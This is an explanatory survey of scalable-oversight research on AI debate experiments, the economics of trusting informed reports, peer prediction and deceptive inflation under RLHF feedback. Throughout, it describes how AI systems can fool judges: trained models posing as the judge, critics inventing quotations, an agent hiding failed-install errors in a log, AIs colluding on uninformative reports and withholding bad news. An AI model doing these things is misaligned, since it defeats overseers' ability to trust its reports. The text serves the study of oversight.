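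In most later experiments, the story was hidden from the judge, who had to choose between the right answer to a question about it and a tempting wrong one. The questions were hard reading questions from a dataset called QuALITY. Parrish and colleagues found in two 2022 studies that one or two rounds of written arguments did not help people who hadn't read the full story. In one of the studies, short extracts from the story did help.

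*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used stronger debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, and let the debates run until the judge chose to stop. Each debater could include up to 250 characters of certified quotation per turn, so a round revealed at most 1.8% of an average story. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although a consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges' accuracy did not differ between debate and consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not yet have been good enough at arguing or deceiving.

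Khan and colleagues then got a clear result with AI debaters. Their debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% | not tested |

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Missing evidence may explain the difference, since in 74% of the consultancies that the human judges got wrong, they had failed to extract the key evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. When a consultant shows no contrary evidence, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote any that exists.

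### How quotation checking works

The judges in these experiments never had to take a debater's word for what the story said. In Khan and colleagues' version, a program checked the quotations as follows:

1. The debater marks part of its argument as a quotation.
2. The program removes punctuation and capital letters from the quotation and the story, then searches the story for exactly those words.
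3. It labels the quotation "verified" if it finds them and "unverified" if it doesn't.
4. The judge, who has instructions to trust only verified quotations, reads the argument with these labels.

This gives the judge trusted access to the hidden text. The debaters decide where the judge looks but can't change the text. A verified quotation is therefore hard evidence, like a signed reading from the clinic's logger, and the argument about indistinguishable worlds no longer applies.

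The check compares only the words and ignores punctuation, so "She was dead?" in the story matches "She was dead." in an argument. It also doesn't show who is speaking, or whether that character is lying. A quotation can prove that something is in the story, but not that something is absent. A debater who says that a captain never leaves her ship therefore relies on the judge to notice that the opponent can't quote her leaving.

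In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. AI judges had the further weakness of sometimes believing quotations labelled unverified.

Khan and colleagues also ran debates and consultancies without quotations, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was less accurate in both, because an AI with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate when it saw only quotations, so the arguments on balance favored the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can provide verified evidence. Without it, they say, a debater could make up a different story in which its answer is right.

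The test without quotations is the closest of these experiments to a judge with no trusted access. But the argument about indistinguishable worlds assumes that a dishonest debater can imitate an honest one perfectly, which the models of 2024 couldn't do. They tended to concede when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the models' training, and the tempting wrong answers in QuALITY reduced the problem without eliminating it. Any accuracy above chance in such a test would therefore partly reflect the debaters' lack of skill at lying, and could disappear if they lied better.

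### When the judge sees the same evidence

Early results with shared evidence were discouraging. In Khan and colleagues' symmetric experiments, GPT-4 did worse on nine out of ten benchmarks when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered directly. Claude 2, a weaker judge, gained nothing from debates between GPT-4 models.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debates with hidden and shared evidence. In its extractive tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and a program checked their quotations from it. In its closed tasks, such as school mathematics and logic puzzles, there was no article and everyone saw the same question. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone, without any article.

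| Judge | Extractive tasks | Closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges here, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no disadvantage on closed tasks that a debate could offset. On the extractive tasks, every judge did best when it could read the article directly.

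The judges' mistakes also differed between the two kinds of task. Judges who could not see the story often just needed a better quotation. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that their strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error that better evidence would not have prevented, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

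### Stronger critics in 2026

By the end of 2024, debate seemed to help mainly when the judge could not see a relevant text. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, reported evidence against this from newer models and harder problems. In their experiments, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic says whether it agrees. A weaker judge, which sees the problem and the solution, then decides whether the solution is right. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to argue against its own assessment. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic.

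Elasky and colleagues score the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Task | Debaters and share of problems they solve alone | Judge and share it solves alone | Change from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
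| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair was 7.3 points. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

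How far a debater outperforms the judge at solving problems does not predict how much debate helps the judge. Qwen3.5-35B solved 13 percentage points more of the code problems than its judge but didn't help it, while Qwen3.5-122B led its judge by less than 9 points and helped a lot. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when two conditions were both met. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections instead of summarising them.

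A good objection in these debates works like a certificate. If a program is faulty, the critic can name an input that produces the wrong output. The judge then only has to trace the program on that input, though it can still make a mistake in doing so. Rebuttals after the first critique made no measurable difference.

The two conditions are still a hypothesis, since they rest on only five pairs of models. The three pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so general ability might explain part of the result. Good test problems are also scarce. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about these experiments, reports that the answer labels in several other datasets were often wrong, and that current models already solve nearly all the problems in some of the remaining datasets.

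### Human judges and unfamiliar science

Experiments in which the judges lack expert knowledge don't clearly belong to either group. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate 100 claims about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. The experiment had no hidden document and no quotation checker, but the debaters knew facts from training that most of the human judges probably didn't.

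Carro and colleagues analysed 507 human judgements from five versions of the experiment. In the version where one person answered a question before and after judging a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. These percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 after. Guessing would get about 46 right, so debate corrected some false beliefs but left the judges only a little better than chance. Consultancy didn't help; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. When several people read the same debate and voted, with confident votes counting more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

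AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (not statistically significant), and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already got most answers right without debate, which left little room for improvement. Carro and colleagues therefore instructed AI judges to start from a true or a false general belief about the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. The comparison with human judges is rough, because an instruction to believe something may not work like a person's real belief.

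### Training models to debate

All of the AI debaters so far were ordinary models instructed to argue. The original proposal was to train debaters on the judge's verdicts, which could make them more honest or better at fooling the judge.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model through self-play to win debates about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. The training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge also became more accurate, so the training did not simply teach the model to mislead.

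Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge saw the whole problem and solution. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its reward went up while its answers got worse. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and at 74.7% with one, and with a critic it stayed near its peak. Accuracy reached 77.3% when the model was trained with an answer key.

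The improvement depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. Without this limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and almost always won. Kenton and colleagues expect current models to end up fooling the judge unless something restrains them. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training improved the solutions while the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections.

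In another test, the researchers turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its replies to under 50 words. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge tended to believe them even though the transcript contained the solution. Khan and colleagues' quotation checker would have labelled these inventions unverified. They built it to give a judge access to a hidden text, but it could also save an overloaded judge the work of checking quotations against a text it can already see. Letting the other model reply to the critic partly compensated for the judge's weakness.

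### Baselines and assigned answers

The size of debate's advantage depends heavily on what it is compared with. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an AI judge in an earlier experiment that believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If such a judge was right in 54% of consultancies, like the AI judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment, it would believe 94% of consultants with the right answer and 86% of those with the wrong one. The judge's belief would then be weak evidence that the consultant was right, with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.09, and almost any other method would look good in comparison.

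Assigned answers also make consultancy look worse than it would be in normal use. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues separately examined cases where the consultant was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself. That choice was right for 88% of the extractive questions, so a judge who always trusted the consultant would be right 88% of the time. In these cases, consultancy gave higher accuracy on the extractive tasks than a debate in which one side could choose its answer. But judges caught the AI's wrong choices far more often in the debate. This may matter more for training than average accuracy, since every wrong answer a judge accepts trains the model to repeat the mistake.

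A difference in results between two studies can't be attributed to hidden evidence alone, because the experiments differ in other ways too. A judge can ignore the debaters and solve a mathematics problem alone, but has to rely on them for questions about fiction. People also did better than AI models at judging the same kind of debate about hidden stories, so a weak result may be partly due to a weak judge.

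### Retrieving evidence or checking reasoning

Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of debate's success with hidden texts comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. Khan and colleagues' results support this explanation. Quotations alone worked better than quotations with arguments, and extra rounds of debate didn't make the judge more accurate, although they gave each side more chances to expose the other's mistakes.

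Consultants could quote the story too, but judges did worse with them than with debaters, so retrieval alone doesn't explain debate's advantage. Competition seems to help by bringing out passages that one side would rather leave out. This is useful to an overseer who is missing information and can confirm what the debaters retrieve. The result is weak evidence on whether debate helps anyone follow difficult reasoning. The 2026 experiments on code, logic and mathematics are better evidence on that question.

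All of these experiments left judges some means of confirmation. Judges of the hidden stories usually had verified quotations, and those who judged code or mathematics could work through the solution themselves. Even Carro and colleagues' participants could compare the arguments with what they already knew. The pharmacist who asks whether the refrigerator lost power overnight may have nothing comparable. To imitate that situation, an experiment would have to hide the story, remove the quotation checker and train both debaters until the one with the wrong answer is as convincing as the one with the right answer. If the theory is right, the judge should then be no more accurate than it would be with the question alone. Khan and colleagues' human judges were 60% accurate in that condition.

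## When an informed party's report can be trusted without a check

An overseer who cannot confirm anything may still know what the informed party stands to gain, and that knowledge can make a report informative. The argument about indistinguishable worlds rests on an assumption that excludes this possibility.

Economists have studied reports from informed parties since the early 1980s. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of their models into two groups. In cheap-talk models the informed party can say anything, while in disclosure models it can withhold information but can't lie.

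### Cheap talk

Suppose an AI system asks its overseer for a share of a computing cluster to run a job. The job needs a share θ, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Only the AI knows θ. The overseer grants a share a and wants a to equal θ, so its loss is (a − θ)². The AI would like b more than the job needs, so its loss is (a − θ − b)².

Let b be 0.1. If the overseer granted every request in full, an AI that needed 0.4 would ask for 0.5. An overseer who expected this would subtract 0.1 from each request, and the AI would then ask for 0.6. The overseer therefore can't rely on exact requests.

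Vague requests can still be reliable. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, prove that in every equilibrium of such a game (where neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone), the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, give the best equilibrium for b = 0.1, where the AI wants 0.1 more than the job needs. It has two intervals. The AI says "small" if the job needs less than 0.3 and "large" otherwise, and the overseer grants the average need in that interval, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the job needs exactly 0.3, the AI would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two grants, so it doesn't care which it gets. If the job needs 0.2, the AI would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it says "small".

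An equilibrium with N intervals exists only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1, a condition that Heller (2026), in *Cheap talk and strategic communication*, also gives. The AI conveys less as b grows:

| AI's bias b | Most intervals possible | Overseer's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

With one interval, the overseer learns nothing and grants 0.5 every time. This is also an equilibrium for every smaller b, because an AI has no reason to choose its words carefully if the overseer ignores them.

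A slightly unreliable channel can reduce the overseer's error. When Blume and colleagues let a random message replace the AI's with probability 1/126, the overseer's average error at b = 0.1 falls from 37/1200 to 36/1200. Because the lowest message might be a random replacement, an overseer who receives it grants a little more. The AI prefers this, so it becomes willing to divide its reports into three intervals. Enough noise allows some communication even when b is between 0.25 and 0.5.

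The overseer has to know b to interpret any of these messages. If it assumes b is 0.1 when b is actually 0.3, the AI will say "large" for every job that needs more than 0.1, which is 90% of jobs instead of the expected 70%. An overseer who knows how needs are distributed can notice this by counting how often the AI says "large", without learning what any single job needed. It could also allow the AI to say "large" for only 70% of jobs. The AI would then do best to say "large" for the jobs that need most, whatever b is, as long as b is the same for every job. But the overseer must get the distribution of needs from somewhere other than the AI.

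### Warnings from an AI with the same aims

When b is zero, the AI has no reason to mislead its overseer, but the overseer may still ignore it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies a human who knows her own preferences and an AI that knows how good its proposed action is. They share a single payoff, but the AI isn't sure how the human values each outcome.

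In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its sensors show whether the shelf bracket is sound, which the operator can't see from the floor. The retrieval is worth 430 on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is failing, and the operator thinks there is a 30% chance that it is failing. The robot can go ahead or ask first. Asking subtracts 100 from the payoff but lets the operator stop the retrieval, and a stopped retrieval is worth 0.

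If the operator treats a request as uninformative, she values the retrieval at

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

and lets it continue. The robot expects this, so asking would only waste 100. It goes ahead without asking even when its sensors show a failing bracket, and the stack will probably fall.

The result is much better if both understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is failing. The operator then stops the retrieval, and the pair lose 100 instead of 840. The robot thinks there is only a 50% chance that the operator objects to the hazard at all, but asking is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 100/840, or about 12%. Averaged over sound and failing brackets, the shared understanding is worth

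0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96

per retrieval.

An operator who ignores the signal would stop the robot only if she already thought the chance of a failing bracket was above 430/1,270, or about 34%. Below that figure, the pair suffer harm that the robot foresaw and that the operator would have prevented if she had a reason to treat the request as a warning.

Tong describes two solutions for when the situation repeats. First, the operator can learn from accidents. A failing bracket causes a toppled stack or a dropped item 90% of the time and a sound one never does, so she learns quickly, but only after the damage. Alternatively, the robot can keep asking. In Tong's model, the operator ignores the first request but takes it into account in the next round. If the pair value each round at a fraction γ of the one before, continuing to ask is better than never asking when the chance that she objects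 is above about 12%/γ.

To learn from the robot's requests, the operator must already know that it asks only when there is a hazard. She can test this by sending someone to look at the bracket. If she just stops the robot, nothing falls whether the warning was right or wrong, so she learns nothing about its accuracy.

### Evidence that the AI can withhold

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that a party with hard evidence may end up revealing all of it, even when free to stay silent. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates their argument with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Each student has a certificate of their average, can choose whether to show it to an employer, and wants the employer's estimate of that average to be as high as possible.

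1. Say that only students with at least 3.8 show their certificates. The others average 2.9, so the employer assumes 2.9 for anyone who stays silent.
2. Everyone above 2.9 now does better by showing a certificate.
3. The students who are still silent average 2.45, so everyone above 2.45 shows one too.
4. Each further round halves the gap between the employer's estimate and 2.0, until silence implies a 2.0.

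Economists call this unravelling. If the employer gave silent students any estimate P above 2.0, all the students above P would speak up. The students who stayed silent would average less than P, so the employer's estimate would be too high.

An overseer can apply the result by assuming the worst about anything the AI leaves out. This works only if the overseer knows what the AI would want to hide and knows that the AI has the evidence. The AI must also lose nothing by showing the evidence. If disclosure leaves a student worse off by the equivalent of 0.2 grade points, students below 2.4 stay silent. There must also be a worst case to assume. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) shows that full disclosure can fail when the possible values have no limit.

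Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back news that would move their firm's share price without affecting its future earnings. Dye's explanation, as Smith presents it, is that investors don't know whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with none. If 10% of the students have no certificate and can't prove it, the quarter or so of certificate holders who are below about 2.48 stay silent.

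Suppose the clinic's AI tries to get the pharmacist to keep the vaccines and can show a signed temperature record. The logger fails to record on 20% of nights, whether or not the power fails. The AI shows the record if there is one and the refrigerator stayed cold. It is silent on the 10% of nights when the power fails, and on another 18% when the power holds but there is no record. When the AI is silent, the probability that the power failed is therefore 10/28, or about 36%. If the pharmacist knew that a record existed, silence would prove that the power had failed.

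Someone who questions an AI is usually in the pharmacist's position. If a model doesn't mention a missing file, perhaps no file was missing, the model didn't detect that one was, or it did and didn't report it. Hummel and colleagues prove that full disclosure is never an equilibrium when only the sender knows whether it is informed. What the sender hides depends on its aims. A manager who only wants a high share price hides the worst news, while one whose interests are closer to the investors' reveals very bad news and hides moderately bad news.

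The overseer can sometimes confirm that the AI is informed. A log of the files the AI opened shows what it received, so the overseer can count the AI's silence about those files against it without reading them all. The AI could respond by not opening files that might contain bad news. No such log shows whether the AI can recall facts it learned in training.

### Opposed parties with the same evidence

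If an overseer doesn't draw these inferences, a rival who wants the opposite decision can help by supplying the missing facts. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition between informed parties can lead even a naive decision maker to the right decision if, whatever the facts and whatever mistake the decision maker is about to make, some party prefers the right decision and can prove the facts that support it.

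The clinic's signed readings were an example, since Bob could use them to expose a power failure that Alice denied. To rely on a rival like Bob, the pharmacist has to know that it has the records and gains by exposing failures. The clinic can confirm that it gave the rival access and set a reward, but it is harder to confirm that the two AIs won't gain more by both keeping quiet, or that training made the rival pursue the reward.

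### Competition between differently biased AIs

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, need neither hard evidence nor direct opposition. A user, Alice, consults k AIs. Her payoff u(a, y) depends on her action a and the unknown state of the world y, and the ith AI has its own payoff Uᵢ(a, y). Collina and colleagues assume that some weighted average of the AIs' payoffs comes close to Alice's:

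|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y,

where the weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1, and c is any constant. If one truthful AI could teach Alice her best action, then in every equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned AI.

Their example is a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by rival drug companies. Each AI is rewarded for better treatment, but also for the use of its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are two drugs, each right for half of patients. Each AI gets 1 if the doctor prescribes the right drug, plus 0.6 if she chooses its sponsor's drug or minus 0.6 if she chooses the rival's. The 0.6 bonus and penalty cancel out when the two AIs' payoffs are averaged, so the average equals the doctor's own payoff.

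Suppose the AIs' advice leads her to prescribe drug A to 70% of patients and to be right 80% of the time. A's AI averages 0.8 + 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 1.04, and B's averages 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56. B's AI would average 1 if it told her everything, because she would then always be right and prescribe each drug half the time. It would therefore switch, so the original advice wasn't an equilibrium.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. In an equilibrium, no AI gains by switching to full honesty. Alice would act in the same way whichever AI told her the truth, so every such switch leads to the same outcome. No AI's payoff is higher under that outcome, so the weighted average of their payoffs is no higher either. That average is nearly Alice's own payoff, so she would gain little or nothing from full honesty.

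The model assumes that each AI commits to a rule for conversing before it sees the case, and that Alice knows every rule and responds perfectly. It also assumes that she and the AIs start with the same probabilities, and that all the AIs have the same information. Collina and colleagues liken committing to a rule to releasing an AI model with fixed weights, whose behaviour users learn from past answers. But users can judge its accuracy from those answers only if somebody later finds out what was true. In another version, Alice evaluates the AIs and then uses only the best one. This removes some of the assumptions about information, but she still has to measure how well she would do with each AI.

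Even if the doctor confirmed that every relevant drug company sponsors an AI, the AIs could still share a bias. If every AI also gains when she prescribes something rather than nothing, no average of their payoffs matches hers, and competition among them doesn't protect her against overtreatment.

Collina and colleagues tested the averaging assumption on ethical judgements, film ratings and opinion polls. The best weighted combination of models came closer to the human or simulated human answers than any single model did. But in the ethics test, the models were 100 rewordings of the prompt that defined the simulated human, so their errors were likely to scatter around the right target. A bias shared by real developers might not average out. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) studies a single misaligned AI, without this kind of competition.

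### The value of different knowledge

Two debaters may also be useful because they know different things. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, treats each model's knowledge as a set of directions in a space of possible answers, and what the overseer values as a single direction of length 1. K is the length of the part of that direction that the better model's knowledge covers, which is also the best score it can reach alone. The other model's private knowledge covers a further part, of length η, at right angles to the first. By Pythagoras's theorem, the two models together can reach √(K² + η²), so the advantage of debate is

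√(K² + η²) − K.

With K = 0.6, the advantage rises from about 0.008 when η is 0.1 to about 0.25 when η is 0.6, so six times as much private knowledge gives about thirty times the advantage. If η = 0, the advantage is zero, and a debate achieves no more than a single model trained on an AI's feedback.

This result doesn't conflict with the experiments in which both debaters had read the same story and still helped a judge who hadn't. Young assumes a judge who scores every answer perfectly, and η measures what one debater knows that the other doesn't, not what the judge is missing. The formula therefore leaves out the benefit of an opponent who points a fallible judge to an error. Young also assumes that both debaters represent answers in the same way, that the score is linear in that representation, and that the debaters play an equilibrium that makes all their knowledge available.

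Young shows that a strong desire to win can cancel the gain. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 if both debaters share what they know, 0.6 if both hold back and 0.3 if only one shares. Each debater also earns a bonus λ for holding back. If the first debater shares and the second then does too, the first earns 0.9. If the first holds back, the second will too, and the first earns 0.6 + λ. When λ is above 0.3, both hold back and the score stays at 0.6.

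An overseer would need to know both η and λ. For two models fine-tuned from the same base, researchers could estimate η from the models' internal representations. Measuring λ would be harder because λ depends on how much weight each model gives to winning.

### Payment for agreement with other reports

An overseer who can't check any report could still reward AIs according to how well their reports predict one another. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser described such a scheme in 2005 and called it peer prediction.

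Suppose two AIs separately review code changes, of which 10% are flawed. Each AI suspects a problem in 80% of flawed changes and 10% of sound ones, and their mistakes are independent. An AI that suspects a problem should put the chance that the other does too at about 43%, while an AI that doesn't should put it at about 12%.

Rewarding the AIs whenever they agree would fail. When one AI notices a problem, the other probably didn't, so the first would do better to report "no problem". Peer prediction instead turns each AI's report into a forecast of the other's. If an AI reports a problem, the overseer enters a 43% forecast that the other will report one too, and if it reports none, the forecast is 12%. The AI is then penalized by the squared error of its forecast.

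If its partner is honest, an AI does best by being honest too. When it has noticed a problem, its expected penalty is 0.245 if it is honest and 0.343 if it isn't. When it has noticed nothing, its expected penalty is 0.103 if it is honest and 0.201 if it isn't.

But the AIs can do better by agreeing to say "no problem" every time. Each forecast then gives a 12% chance to an event that never happens, so the penalty is about 0.014, compared with an average of 0.127 when both are honest. This is also an equilibrium, and the overseer learns nothing from the reports.

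One repair is to reward agreement on the same change and subtract the agreement that would arise by chance, which the overseer estimates by comparing reports on two different changes. Honest AIs agree on the same change about 80.6% of the time and on different changes about 71.8%, so they score about 0.088 on average. AIs that always say "no problem" score 1 − 1 = 0. However, if both AIs swap the words, saying "problem" when they see none and "no problem" when they see one, they score the same 0.088 as honest AIs. The overseer therefore needs some outside knowledge of what the words mean, such as one change it knows to be flawed.

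Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) works without telling the overseer these probabilities in advance. Each member of a large group gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. An answer earns

log(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is the geometric mean, and a second score rewards accurate predictions. The formula favors answers that turn out more common than the group expected. People who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than others do, so they expect the group to underestimate their own answer.

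Suppose many AIs review the same flawed change. About 80% report a problem, although on average they predicted that only about 33% would. Reporting a problem therefore scores log(0.80/0.33), or about 0.88, while reporting none scores about −1.14. An AI that noticed a problem doesn't know that the change is flawed, but it expects to score about 0.26 for reporting the problem and −0.50 for denying that it noticed one. This result depends on a large group of AIs that share starting beliefs and form their impressions separately. Swapping "problem" and "no problem" in every answer and prediction again leaves every score the same.

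Language models may not form their impressions independently. Young cites a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, which found that frontier models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. If two models tend to miss the same flaw, each one's report predicts the other's mistake, and the payment rewards them for making the same mistake.

Both AIs could also base their reports on something easier to see than a flaw, such as length. Suppose they report a problem in exactly the longer half of the changes, without reviewing any code. Their reports match every time on the same change and half the time on different changes, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 under the repaired scheme, more than five times what honest review earns.

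Peer prediction therefore requires the overseer to know that the AIs care about the payment and aren't using a shared shortcut. The overseer can stop them from exchanging messages, but it can't remove what they share from training, and their agreement won't show whether they reviewed the code. The overseer could plant known flaws in a few short changes and see whether the AIs report them, provided the AIs can't tell which changes are tests.

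## Training on feedback from an evaluator who sees less

An AI that learns from human feedback can mislead its evaluators without planning to, because training strengthens whatever behaviour they approve of, even when they approve only because they can't see all of it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this effect in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. One of their examples is an AI that runs commands on a user's computer while the user sees only a log file.

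### The score that training maximises

Let w be everything that happens while the AI works on a task, and let G(w) be the score the evaluator would give with full knowledge of w. The evaluator has only the observations O(w), and after seeing them believes with probability B(v | O(w)) that v is what happened. The believed score is the average

G_obs(w) = Σ B(v | O(w)) × G(v),

where the sum covers every possible course of events v.

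In the model, the evaluator compares two sets of observations at a time and prefers the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is the first believed score minus the second, and β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the higher one. The frequency of each choice therefore reveals d. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns G_obs, up to a constant that makes no difference to training, and the developers mistake it for G. They then adjust the AI's policy π, the rule by which it chooses its actions, to maximise

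J_obs(π) = the average of G_obs(w) over the events that π leads to.

The evaluator actually wants a high J(π), the same average for G(w). The two averages would be equal if the evaluator knew the policy exactly and drew perfect conclusions from it, because such an evaluator could work out the average score without observing anything. Real evaluators know far less about a policy that is still changing.

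### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

In any particular case, the evaluator may overestimate or underestimate the AI's work:

E⁺(w) = max(0, G_obs(w) − G(w)),

E⁻(w) = max(0, G(w) − G_obs(w)).

Let Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) be the averages of these errors under a policy π. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing π with a reference policy π₀:

- *Deceptive inflation*: Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π₀) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π₀). The evaluator overestimates the policy by more, and it looks better.
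- *Overjustification*: Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π₀) and J(π) < J(π₀). The evaluator underestimates the policy by less, but it does worse work.

The first definition doesn't require the AI to intend anything. For the second, Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. If the student spends the whole hour describing last week's work, the adviser is better informed about it, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

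The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. Let π* be a truly optimal policy that doesn't maximise J_obs, and let π′ be a policy that maximises J_obs but isn't truly optimal. Then π′, relative to π*, must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. Since G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻ in every case, the averages satisfy

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π).

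Going from π* to π′ raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side must rise. This means that either Ē⁺ has increased or Ē⁻ has decreased. An increase in Ē⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a decrease in Ē⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

### Hidden errors in a log file

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics cards. It can discard any error messages by adding a few characters to the command. A successful installation appears in the log either way. If the installation fails and the agent has discarded the errors, the log looks as if the agent never tried.

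These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper. A successful installation is worth 10, no attempt 0, a failure that appears in the log −4, and a hidden failure −6. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, a trusting user thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, so the believed score is 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. A suspicious user puts the chance at 80%, which gives −4.8.

| Chance that installation succeeds | Policy | J | J_obs, trusting user | J_obs, suspicious user |
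|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Try, log errors | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| 60% | Try, hide errors | 3.60 | 5.52 | 4.08 |
| 60% | Don't try | 0 | −1.20 | −4.80 |
| 20% | Try, log errors | −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| 20% | Try, hide errors | −2.80 | 1.04 | −1.84 |
| 20% | Don't try | 0 | −1.20 | −4.80 |

When an attempt has a 60% chance of success, the best policy is to try and to log any errors. Feedback from a trusting user instead trains the agent to hide errors. This raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.92, so it counts as deceptive inflation. Training finds the best policy if the user's suspicion is above two-thirds.

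Suspicion doesn't help when the chance of success is only 20% and the agent shouldn't try at all. A suspicious user would take an empty log for a hidden failure, so their feedback trains the agent to try openly. This is overjustification, and it leads to an average loss of 1.2. No level of suspicion would train this agent to leave CUDA alone. If it tries and hides its errors, a failure looks exactly like not trying and a success looks better, so hiding always earns a higher J_obs than not trying.

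### What feedback leaves undetermined

Part of the problem is that standard RLHF treats the believed score as the true one. Suppose the developers instead know exactly what the evaluator sees and believes, and look for a G that explains the feedback. Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback then determines G only up to a constant and any difference D for which

Σ B(v | o) × D(v) = 0 for every set of observations o.

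Like G, D must be a sum of rewards for the states the system passes through. They call the set of these differences the ambiguity. An evaluator whose true scores were G + D would make each choice as often as one whose true scores were G, so collecting more comparisons can't remove the ambiguity.

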